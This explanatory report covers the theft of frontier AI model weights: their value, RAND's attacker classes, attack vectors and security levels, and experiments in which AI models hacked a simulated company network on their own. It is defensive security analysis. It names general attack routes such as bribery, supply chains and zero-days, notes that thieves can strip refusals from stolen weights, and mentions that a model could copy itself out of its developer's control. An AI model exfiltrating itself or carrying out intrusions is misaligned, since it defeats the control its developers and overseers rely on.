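# Theft of AI model weights, and whether publicity about a model draws attackers

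## What model weights are and why someone would steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by weights and adds other weights in a very long series of steps, and turns the result back into text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model, so companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights on servers they control. Customers send questions and get answers through an application programming interface (API). Weight theft means copying the weights without permission, whether by hacking, through an insider or by physical access to the machines.

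Training sets a model's weights, which start as random values. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write, program and reason. Later rounds of training, on much less data, teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, which affects what a thief can do with them.

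### A costly file that is cheap to use

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model, including the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026.

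Even these figures leave out most of the spending, because the final run comes after a long series of experiments and discarded models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12% respectively. Budgets have grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending alone at nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that presumably goes on serving customers. How much of the research spending a thief saves is debatable. The weights contain the result of the experiments, but a thief who wants to build the next model still lacks the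 record of what worked.

Using the finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and at that rate GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The best models are not much cheaper today. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the prices of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a thousand-word answer costs about two cents.

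The size of the file depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bytes each one takes. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists 1 trillion parameters for the older Kimi K2, 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that comes with the model, lists a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) gives the size of the official file as about 1.56 terabytes, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's as about 0.9 terabytes.

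Companies that keep their weights closed generally do not publish parameter counts. Estimates for GPT-4 range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters. Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI estimated 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, based on how many facts the model could recall. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, gives the 90% interval around that estimate as 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, or about 6 to 57 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The most one can safely say is that a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, probably takes up between one terabyte and several tens of terabytes.

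RAND says this size helps defenders, since they can notice or block a transfer of terabytes more easily than one of a few megabytes. On a fast connection, though, even terabytes can be moved quickly. The cloud company Hyperstack reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that it downloaded all of Kimi K3 onto four servers at once in about 32 minutes.

### What a thief gains

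A company that serves a model through an API can watch what customers ask and close the accounts of those who misuse it, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever has the weights can also train away the model's refusals. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, made both points in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo based the point about refusals on what people learned from Meta's Llama model after it leaked in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

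It is less clear how much a thief would learn from the weights about building such models. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the thief would learn little beyond the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation. If the company trained the model on its own internal documents, though, the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken the research secrets too.

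For a rival company or a state, the main gain may be time. Nevo thought in 2024 that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now looks high for models already on sale, because anyone can download Kimi K3, which at its release came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Stealing an unreleased model could save an attacker more time, especially if the model's maker uses it to speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could steal to speed up its own research.

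This reasoning about leads doesn't apply to someone who wants a model for a single terrible purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Nevo worries most about this case, where it doesn't matter that the company has a better model a few months later.

### What a thief still needs

To use stolen weights, a thief would also need computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, according to RAND. Nevo adds some skill in machine learning, and calls all of these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

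Kimi K3 shows roughly how much computing power a thief would need, since anyone who downloads it also has to find hardware to run it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or at least 16 of the smaller B200. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips, which it rents out together for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. That cluster accepted at most 49 requests at a time. A well-funded criminal group could afford to query a stolen model of this size, but serving it to millions of people would take many such clusters.

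Both teams also had help that a thief would lack. Moonshot AI had made the design public, and vLLM's engineers had written new memory management and faster routines for its unusual structure before the release. Hyperstack's server was answering questions eleven minutes after launch because software for the model already existed. Someone who stole a closed model would have to write that software or steal the company's own. Learning the architecture would probably be easier. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The larger obstacle is probably the engineering labour, which a state or a rival laboratory has and a lone hacker may not.

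### Motives, and why open resale is seldom one of them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Nevo says those at the lower end are usually after money or amusement, while states have strategic and military reasons. Banerjee suggests that thieves might want to misuse a model without safeguards, use it before its release, or sell it privately to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more. Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open. Banerjee also says a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

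Selling the public access to a stolen model is a poor way to make money from it. The owner has more chips and runs them at a larger scale, so a thief could hardly beat its price. If the owner had been holding the model back, it could release it and win over the thief's customers. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are only months behind the best closed ones, which limits what anyone would pay. The owner could also prove the theft. Banerjee suggests training the model beforehand to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, which the company can then type into a suspicious service. For a state, exposure would also bring diplomatic trouble, and every AI company would tighten its security before the next attempt.

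Banerjee calls the essay hastily written and offers no data, but most of these arguments need little data. They are weakest when the thief sells on a hidden market. Criminals who want a model that refuses nothing cannot buy it from the owner, so a thief selling to them would not have to undercut the owner's price. The argument about open-weight models still applies, because criminals can remove the refusals from those models too.

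### Theft, access, distillation and publication

Four different events can put a model, or something like it, into other hands:

- In weight theft, someone copies the weights without permission and can then run the model for as long as they like.
- In unauthorised access, someone uses a model they have no right to use, for instance with a stolen password, while the weights stay on the company's servers.
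- In distillation, someone trains another model on a model's answers, which copies some of its abilities but not its weights.
- In publication by the owner, the developer itself puts the weights online, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, and cannot take them back.

People often call distillation theft. A White House memo on distillation, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), alleged in April 2026 that actors mostly based in China were using proxy accounts to evade detection and extract the abilities of American models. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued an advisory whose title, as given in the NSA's notice, accuses AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others, and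 describes millions of exchanges with American models. These accusations concern questions sent to models and the answers that came back, and are not evidence that anyone copied a weights file.

A rival that can nearly match a model through distillation, which means copying it through queries, has less reason to risk stealing its weights. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of such copying as only low to moderate. Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement on open-weights models that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it to within a few months.

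### The publicity claim

The claim is that publicity about how powerful a model is, whether from the company or from news reports, increases the number, skill or effort of people who try to steal its weights, even if they fail. An increase in any one of the three would make the claim true, but the consequences differ a lot. A hundred more amateurs may make no difference to a company that already stops amateurs, while one more state operation could succeed in stealing the weights.

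The claim that publicity about a model draws attackers is causal, so testing it means comparing a publicized model with the same model kept quiet. This is hard because most powerful models are announced, and thieves have reason to want powerful models anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the attraction of closed models to their cost and capability. These could attract attackers without any publicity, provided that attackers heard about the model from customers or informants.

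One useful test of whether publicity draws attackers would compare the number of attempted thefts before and after an announcement with the numbers at a similar company that announced nothing in the same weeks. Attackers' chat logs or court testimony could show why they picked a target. Cases from other industries may also help, if a firm became better known for reasons unrelated to what it had worth stealing. A rise in reported attacks after a launch would be weaker evidence on its own, since a launch also gives attackers new services to probe and makes defenders and journalists look harder. The counts should exclude distillation campaigns, because most of them need a service to query and so tend to follow a launch whether or not anyone is trying to steal the weights.

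People easily confuse the claim that publicity draws attackers with the claim that leaked technical details make an attack easier. Details such as where a model runs, who has access to it and what software surrounds it affect the chance of success once someone has decided to attack. A company could advertise its test scores without revealing any of these details, so either claim could be true and the other false. To test the second claim, a company could hire two equally skilled teams to attack the same system and give only one team the details. Investigations of real break-ins also help when they establish what the intruders knew beforehand and where they learned it.

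People disagree about whether describing strong defences persuades attackers to go elsewhere or shows determined ones where the gaps are. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly publish, but it also wants outsiders to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. Useful evidence would show whether attackers who have read about a target's defences choose it less often, and whether intruders have used published security documents. Comparing companies that publish with companies that do not is less informative than it seems, because those with good security are probably readier to talk about it, and they might have fewer break-ins because of the security itself.

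## Expert estimates of who could steal weights, and how

The most detailed estimates of who could steal a frontier model's weights are in a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. It describes five classes of attacker, 38 ways of getting at the weights and five levels of defence, and later proposals for protecting weights mostly use the same terms. The estimates are expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by having a state's best hackers attack an AI company, so it matters how the team arrived at them.

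### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two were experts on insider threats. The team also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and news stories, mainly to find real cases that supported its claims.

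The report calls each way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. The team listed a vector if they found a successful attack that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. For a few advanced methods, the team accepted several experts' word that attackers had used them in secret.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The team showed them draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore a rough centre of opinion, not true averages. The team overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's view, for instance that criminals were incapable of an attack they had already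 carried out.

### Thirty-eight ways in

The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, ways into networks that seem out of reach, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people.

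Many of the recorded attacks used publicly known techniques. For example, intruders got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix was released. More capable attackers also use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND expects such attackers to have several available at any time.

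Suppliers are often easier to attack than the organisations they supply. Hackers who took the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning system. Jeffrey Ladish, in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, said Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, and used to work on Anthropic's security team.

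Physical attacks have involved both deception and force. Thieves posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office. Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country. Disconnecting a network from the internet gives incomplete protection. RAND cites a study that found 17 families of malware built to reach disconnected networks through USB devices, all probably the work of states. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be isolated, made unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

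The experts felt least sure about the attack vectors specific to AI. Researchers have extracted a small part of some OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries. Expert opinions on extracting a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously impossible. RAND also counts distillation as a vector, although it doesn't take the weights themselves.

These cases show that each method has worked before, and some of the victims were organisations that took security seriously. Few of the cases involved an AI company, though, and someone stealing personnel records doesn't have to move a file of several terabytes.

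### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attackers by operational capacity (OC), the resources they can put into a single operation. The figures below are upper limits, and the budgets exclude tools and networks the attacker already had.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Lone professional hackers |
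| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operations by leading states |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

OC3 includes both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. Most insiders have neither the money nor the skills of a syndicate, but they have access.

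The same government can be behind both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 ordinary operations (OC4) a year, but only a handful at the highest priority (OC5). The kind of operation an AI company faces therefore depends on how badly a government wants its model. Jeffrey Ladish says SL4 might be enough for a company that is, for example, number 400 on China's list of priorities.

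If publicity about a model's abilities persuaded a government to make its developer a top target, the budget for the operation against that company could rise a hundredfold, even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

### What the scores say

The scores run from 1, which means up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, which means more than 80%. Each step covers 20 percentage points. These are RAND's scores for ten of the vectors:

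| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using flaws that have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
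| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a disconnected network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizing the site with soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors and never more than 3. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 of them, including all five that work through people, while an ordinary state operation scores 5 on only nine. According to the report's text, eight vectors are feasible only for states, but its table shows nine, including getting a spy hired, armed break-ins, and reading secrets from a machine's electrical or acoustic emissions.

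For these scores, the experts assumed an average technology company with SL1 security and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker a useful step closer to the weights. A real theft might need several such steps. The scores therefore shouldn't be read as the odds of stealing a frontier model. They also apply to an attacker who has already set out to steal the weights, so they don't measure how many people will try.

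The risk of theft can depend heavily on how many attackers try. A 10% chance of success would earn a score of 1, but if ten attackers each had that chance and their results were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the results are not independent, because attackers who rely on the same trick will mostly fail against the same defence. Ten amateurs running the same downloaded program are little more dangerous than one. More attackers raise the risk most when they use different methods or when the company's defences vary from week to week.

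Some of the scores are probably out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change fast, among them deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all the AI-specific ones. It did not include finding zero-days, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, reported that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the core of Linux, the operating system that most servers run. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects America's adversaries to get models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos eventually. The classes use headcount and budget as a measure of skill, but AI reduces the people and money needed for a given level of skill. A lone hacker with $10,000 may now be able to do some of what took a team in 2024.

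### Security levels SL1 to SL5

Each security level (SL) matches a class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most ordinary operations by leading states. For SL5, the highest level, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that a system would stop most top-priority state operations.

The team assigned each defence to a security level by finding the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on the relevant attack vector. For bribery, that class is OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. The team then adjusted the lists with the experts' help. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

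Most of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary good practice for a technology company. At SL1, a company requires a second proof of identity at login, restricts access to sensitive data, updates its software and benefits from its cloud provider's security. SL2 adds guarded data centres, encryption whenever the weights move, outside reviews and a rule that the weights stay on servers, not laptops. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

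At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker is already inside or has studied its systems for longer than its own developers have. It keeps the weights in a few controlled places, reduces the number of people with access to them, and requires those people to work through software that hinders copying. It pays elite outside teams to attack it and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It builds two independent layers of defence so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

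SL4 sacrifices much more convenience, because the company no longer relies on software alone. Hardware enforces an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them. The security team looks for zero-days itself, the company vets its investors, and the number of independent security layers rises to four.

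SL5 doubles that to eight. The weights, except for the copies that serve customers, sit on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and software and hardware come from the company or from extremely reliable suppliers. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

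The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens, and whether egress limits work at all. They agreed that insiders are a danger and that confidential computing is promising.

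### A bribed employee at each level

Technical defences alone do little against bribery, because the bribed employee already has authorised access. RAND's cases include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied purely for money, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. Recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. For instance, they could tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that their help will slow it down. This deception makes the approach more likely to succeed, and safer for the recruiter if the employee reports it.

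At SL1 or SL2, a bribed engineer with permission to read the weights could probably just copy them. SL2 includes logs of sensitive actions, so the company might later find out who did it.

At SL3, the same engineer probably can't read the raw weights. Access goes through restricted software, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and staff and automated systems monitor for unusual activity. The briber also needs a second recruit or a technical flaw. At SL4, hardware limits how fast even two corrupt colleagues can move data out, whatever permissions they hold, and the company tests employees' integrity from time to time. SL5 rules would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

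*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how the top security level might work for staff. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that is preparing AI companies for that level. The draft divides employees into five tiers. Only those in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months, and they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Any operation on the weights needs authorisation from two people.

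A state could respond by bribing two people, or by training a spy to apply for the job. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have a limited ability to vet staff and may need the government's help. It is unknown how much these measures would lower the odds of a successful bribe. RAND scored bribery only against a company with SL1 security.

### Plans for reaching SL5

In 2024, RAND thought standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Plans since then mostly address this by disconnecting these systems from the internet.

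Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology. The task force started in March 2025, and its technical side now has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. It aims to make companies able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft standard covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

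Thiergart and colleagues intend their design mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, a model is worth more to the company for internal work than for serving customers, so the company could accept keeping it offline. Researchers work on a large network that can span several sites but has no link to the outside. Within this network, small "weight enclaves", each in a single building, hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth prevents the weights from being copied out quickly, even if every other defence fails. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, with double-door entrances, shielding against electronic leaks and no wireless devices.

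The draft's restrictions would make AI research awkward. Companies increasingly spread training over several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, anything above the bandwidth limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. The task force admits that multi-site training may prove infeasible and lists the security of long-distance links as an open question.

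Current chips are another obstacle to protecting weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when the rest of the computer is compromised. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and designers of commercial chips generally do not consider physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add these protections before a design is final, so AI companies need to request them years ahead.

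RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre that only runs finished models. Its systems would be strictly separated, with devices that let data through in only one direction and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. RAND says such a centre could be built today with proven technology, a big change from its position in 2024. But the software would be fixed and the connections few, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The plan is still untested, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping.

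Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the cost of Security Level 5 (SL5). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo puts full-scale SL5 facilities in the tens of billions of dollars and wants the US government to own them. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget and up to five years of research, but called the cost estimate poorly calibrated. IAPS suggests a small pilot to find out what is feasible and how much it would cost.

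*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were only moving from SL2 to SL3. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that his team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

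None of these proposals changes RAND's definitions. Nevo still uses the five levels, and the task force takes its description of the enemy almost unchanged from OC5.

### Can a company keep out a determined state?

Pessimists argue that a top state will break in anyway, and that trying to stop it would cripple the company. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sets out this case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* before rejecting it. He points out that an attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz even though Iran took great care to protect it. AI companies depend on a complex network of suppliers and hire many foreign staff who could not get a security clearance. When Brundage wrote, no AI company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one whose security halved the speed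 of its research would soon lose its lead, and perhaps its researchers too.

Brundage replies that a company needn't protect everything, and that weights are well suited to protection. They are very large, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, because customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. A data centre could let queries and answers through in fixed formats and limited volumes, and hold anything else for review. Brundage compares protecting weights to protecting the private keys that secure online commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while the whole internet relies on them. Companies and governments could also share the cost of developing the security tools.

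Weights are somewhat harder to protect than the comparison with keys suggests. A key can stay for years in a small sealed device that does one simple job, while a frontier model runs on many chips at once and its engineers keep changing the software around it. RAND recommends developing devices for AI that work like the ones that guard keys, which implies that suitable ones did not exist in 2024. Brundage's argument is much stronger for a closed facility with fixed software than for a product that serves millions of people and changes every week, where the pessimists probably have the stronger case for now.

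Even so, a defence that eventually fails can be worth having. Open-weight models are so close behind that a state that needs an extra year to steal a model may by then be able to download one as good. Jeffrey Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target, but that attacks are expensive enough to make them choose carefully. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. Thiergart thinks reaching SL5 in time is still possible with great effort, and is certain that the effort can at least make attacks much more expensive.

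Delay helps less if an intruder remains undetected, because they can then take each new model as it appears. It would also help little if the stolen model could speed up AI research, since a few months might then decide who leads.

### Source code and training methods

Someone who cannot get the weights might steal the knowledge of how to make them. Thiergart considers such secrets even harder to secure than weights, because some fit into a couple of lines of code. Limits on outbound data also can't prevent an employee from explaining an idea to a new employer in a sentence or two.

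These secrets are valuable because a rival that stole a few years' worth of improvements could do far more with the chips it already had. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

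Their study, also from RAND, adapts the 2024 framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models. It lists 44 attack vectors and adds five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). It keeps the existing levels for weights but calls them WSL1 to WSL5. A company might sensibly aim for WSL4 and only ISL2 if it thought attackers were more interested in its weights than in its insights.

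In 2024, experts gave amateurs and lone professionals almost no chance of stealing weights by bribing an employee. For the theft of methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated exploiting people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker may not have to bribe anyone, because employees reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks.

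The main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method, with stricter divisions at each higher level. At ISL4 and ISL5, this could include limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than guarding weights would. Brundage suspects that protecting most such secrets would cost too much, and would focus on protecting weights instead.

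Whether training methods are more valuable to steal than weights depends on the thief. A government with plenty of chips and engineers might gain more from a method that improves all its future models than from one set of weights that will soon be out of date. A terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need the weights, because it cannot afford to train a frontier model. Protecting the weights would therefore stop the terrorist group, but the government would still have a good alternative in stealing the methods, though it would have to pay for training. Stealing the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train them.

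### How far to trust the estimates

The ranking of attackers is reliable but adds little information, because RAND defined each class as having all the capabilities of the class below it. The gaps between the classes are more informative, but the evidence about states is thin. The experts agreed more about the three weaker classes than about OC4 and OC5. Only six of the 32 experts were government security specialists, who are the most likely to know what states can do but the least free to discuss it.

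The estimates are probably too low for states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Jeffrey Ladish similarly notes that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records never appeared in public reports of attacks. Outsiders also tend to overestimate what an attack costs a state, because they include the cost of developing a tool that the state already owns and can reuse.

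The estimates could also overstate the risk. A list of successful attacks leaves out the failures, so it can show that bribery works but not how often. Stuxnet, the operation against Natanz, is famous partly because it succeeded. People who work in security also spend much of their time studying break-ins, which may make them more pessimistic than the facts justify.

Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to carry out test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and the login details of real insiders. These exercises could show whether SL4 or SL5 measures stop attackers with a state's skills. They would still not match an OC5 operation, in which 1,000 people work for years, and the agencies might well keep the results secret.

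## Experiments on breaking in, taking weights out and detecting it

To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to break in, reach the file and move it out before anyone stops them. Since late 2025, researchers have tested parts of this process that RAND could only ask experts to score. Each experiment covers one stage, usually on a simulated network or a small open-weight model.

### AI models that hack a company network

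The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of them broke in without human help in every run they completed. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route left in on purpose.

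The network imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network has separate parts for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated tools look for malicious activity on each machine. The models started without a password on a computer connected to the network, and had to gain administrative control of the research machines. AISI gave them this goal and no other guidance.

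| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to resist attack for much longer. Both Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded only three successes in its ten attempts.

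Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest patches.

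Other conditions could have made the task harder. The models had no internet access. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with more time, better tools or a human helper.

The lack of a security team probably limits what the results show about weight theft more than the extra access does. A company at SL3 already assumes an attacker is inside, but it relies on noticing what the attacker does next. The models also had to recover only a short password record, while a thief would have to take out a file of a terabyte or more.

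Tests on real products gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), describes tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### What cheap hacking does to the estimates

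RAND's weakest class of attacker is one amateur with a few days and $1,000. In 2024, RAND's experts gave such a person the lowest possible score for finding a zero-day. A budget of $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, each lasting less than a day. If amateurs could rent this kind of skill, RAND's classes would differ much less in hacking ability, though still in their ability to bribe employees, plant spies, compromise suppliers and enter buildings.

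For now, amateurs cannot simply pay for access to this skill. OpenAI says both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's results support that rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards, misuse an approved account or wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

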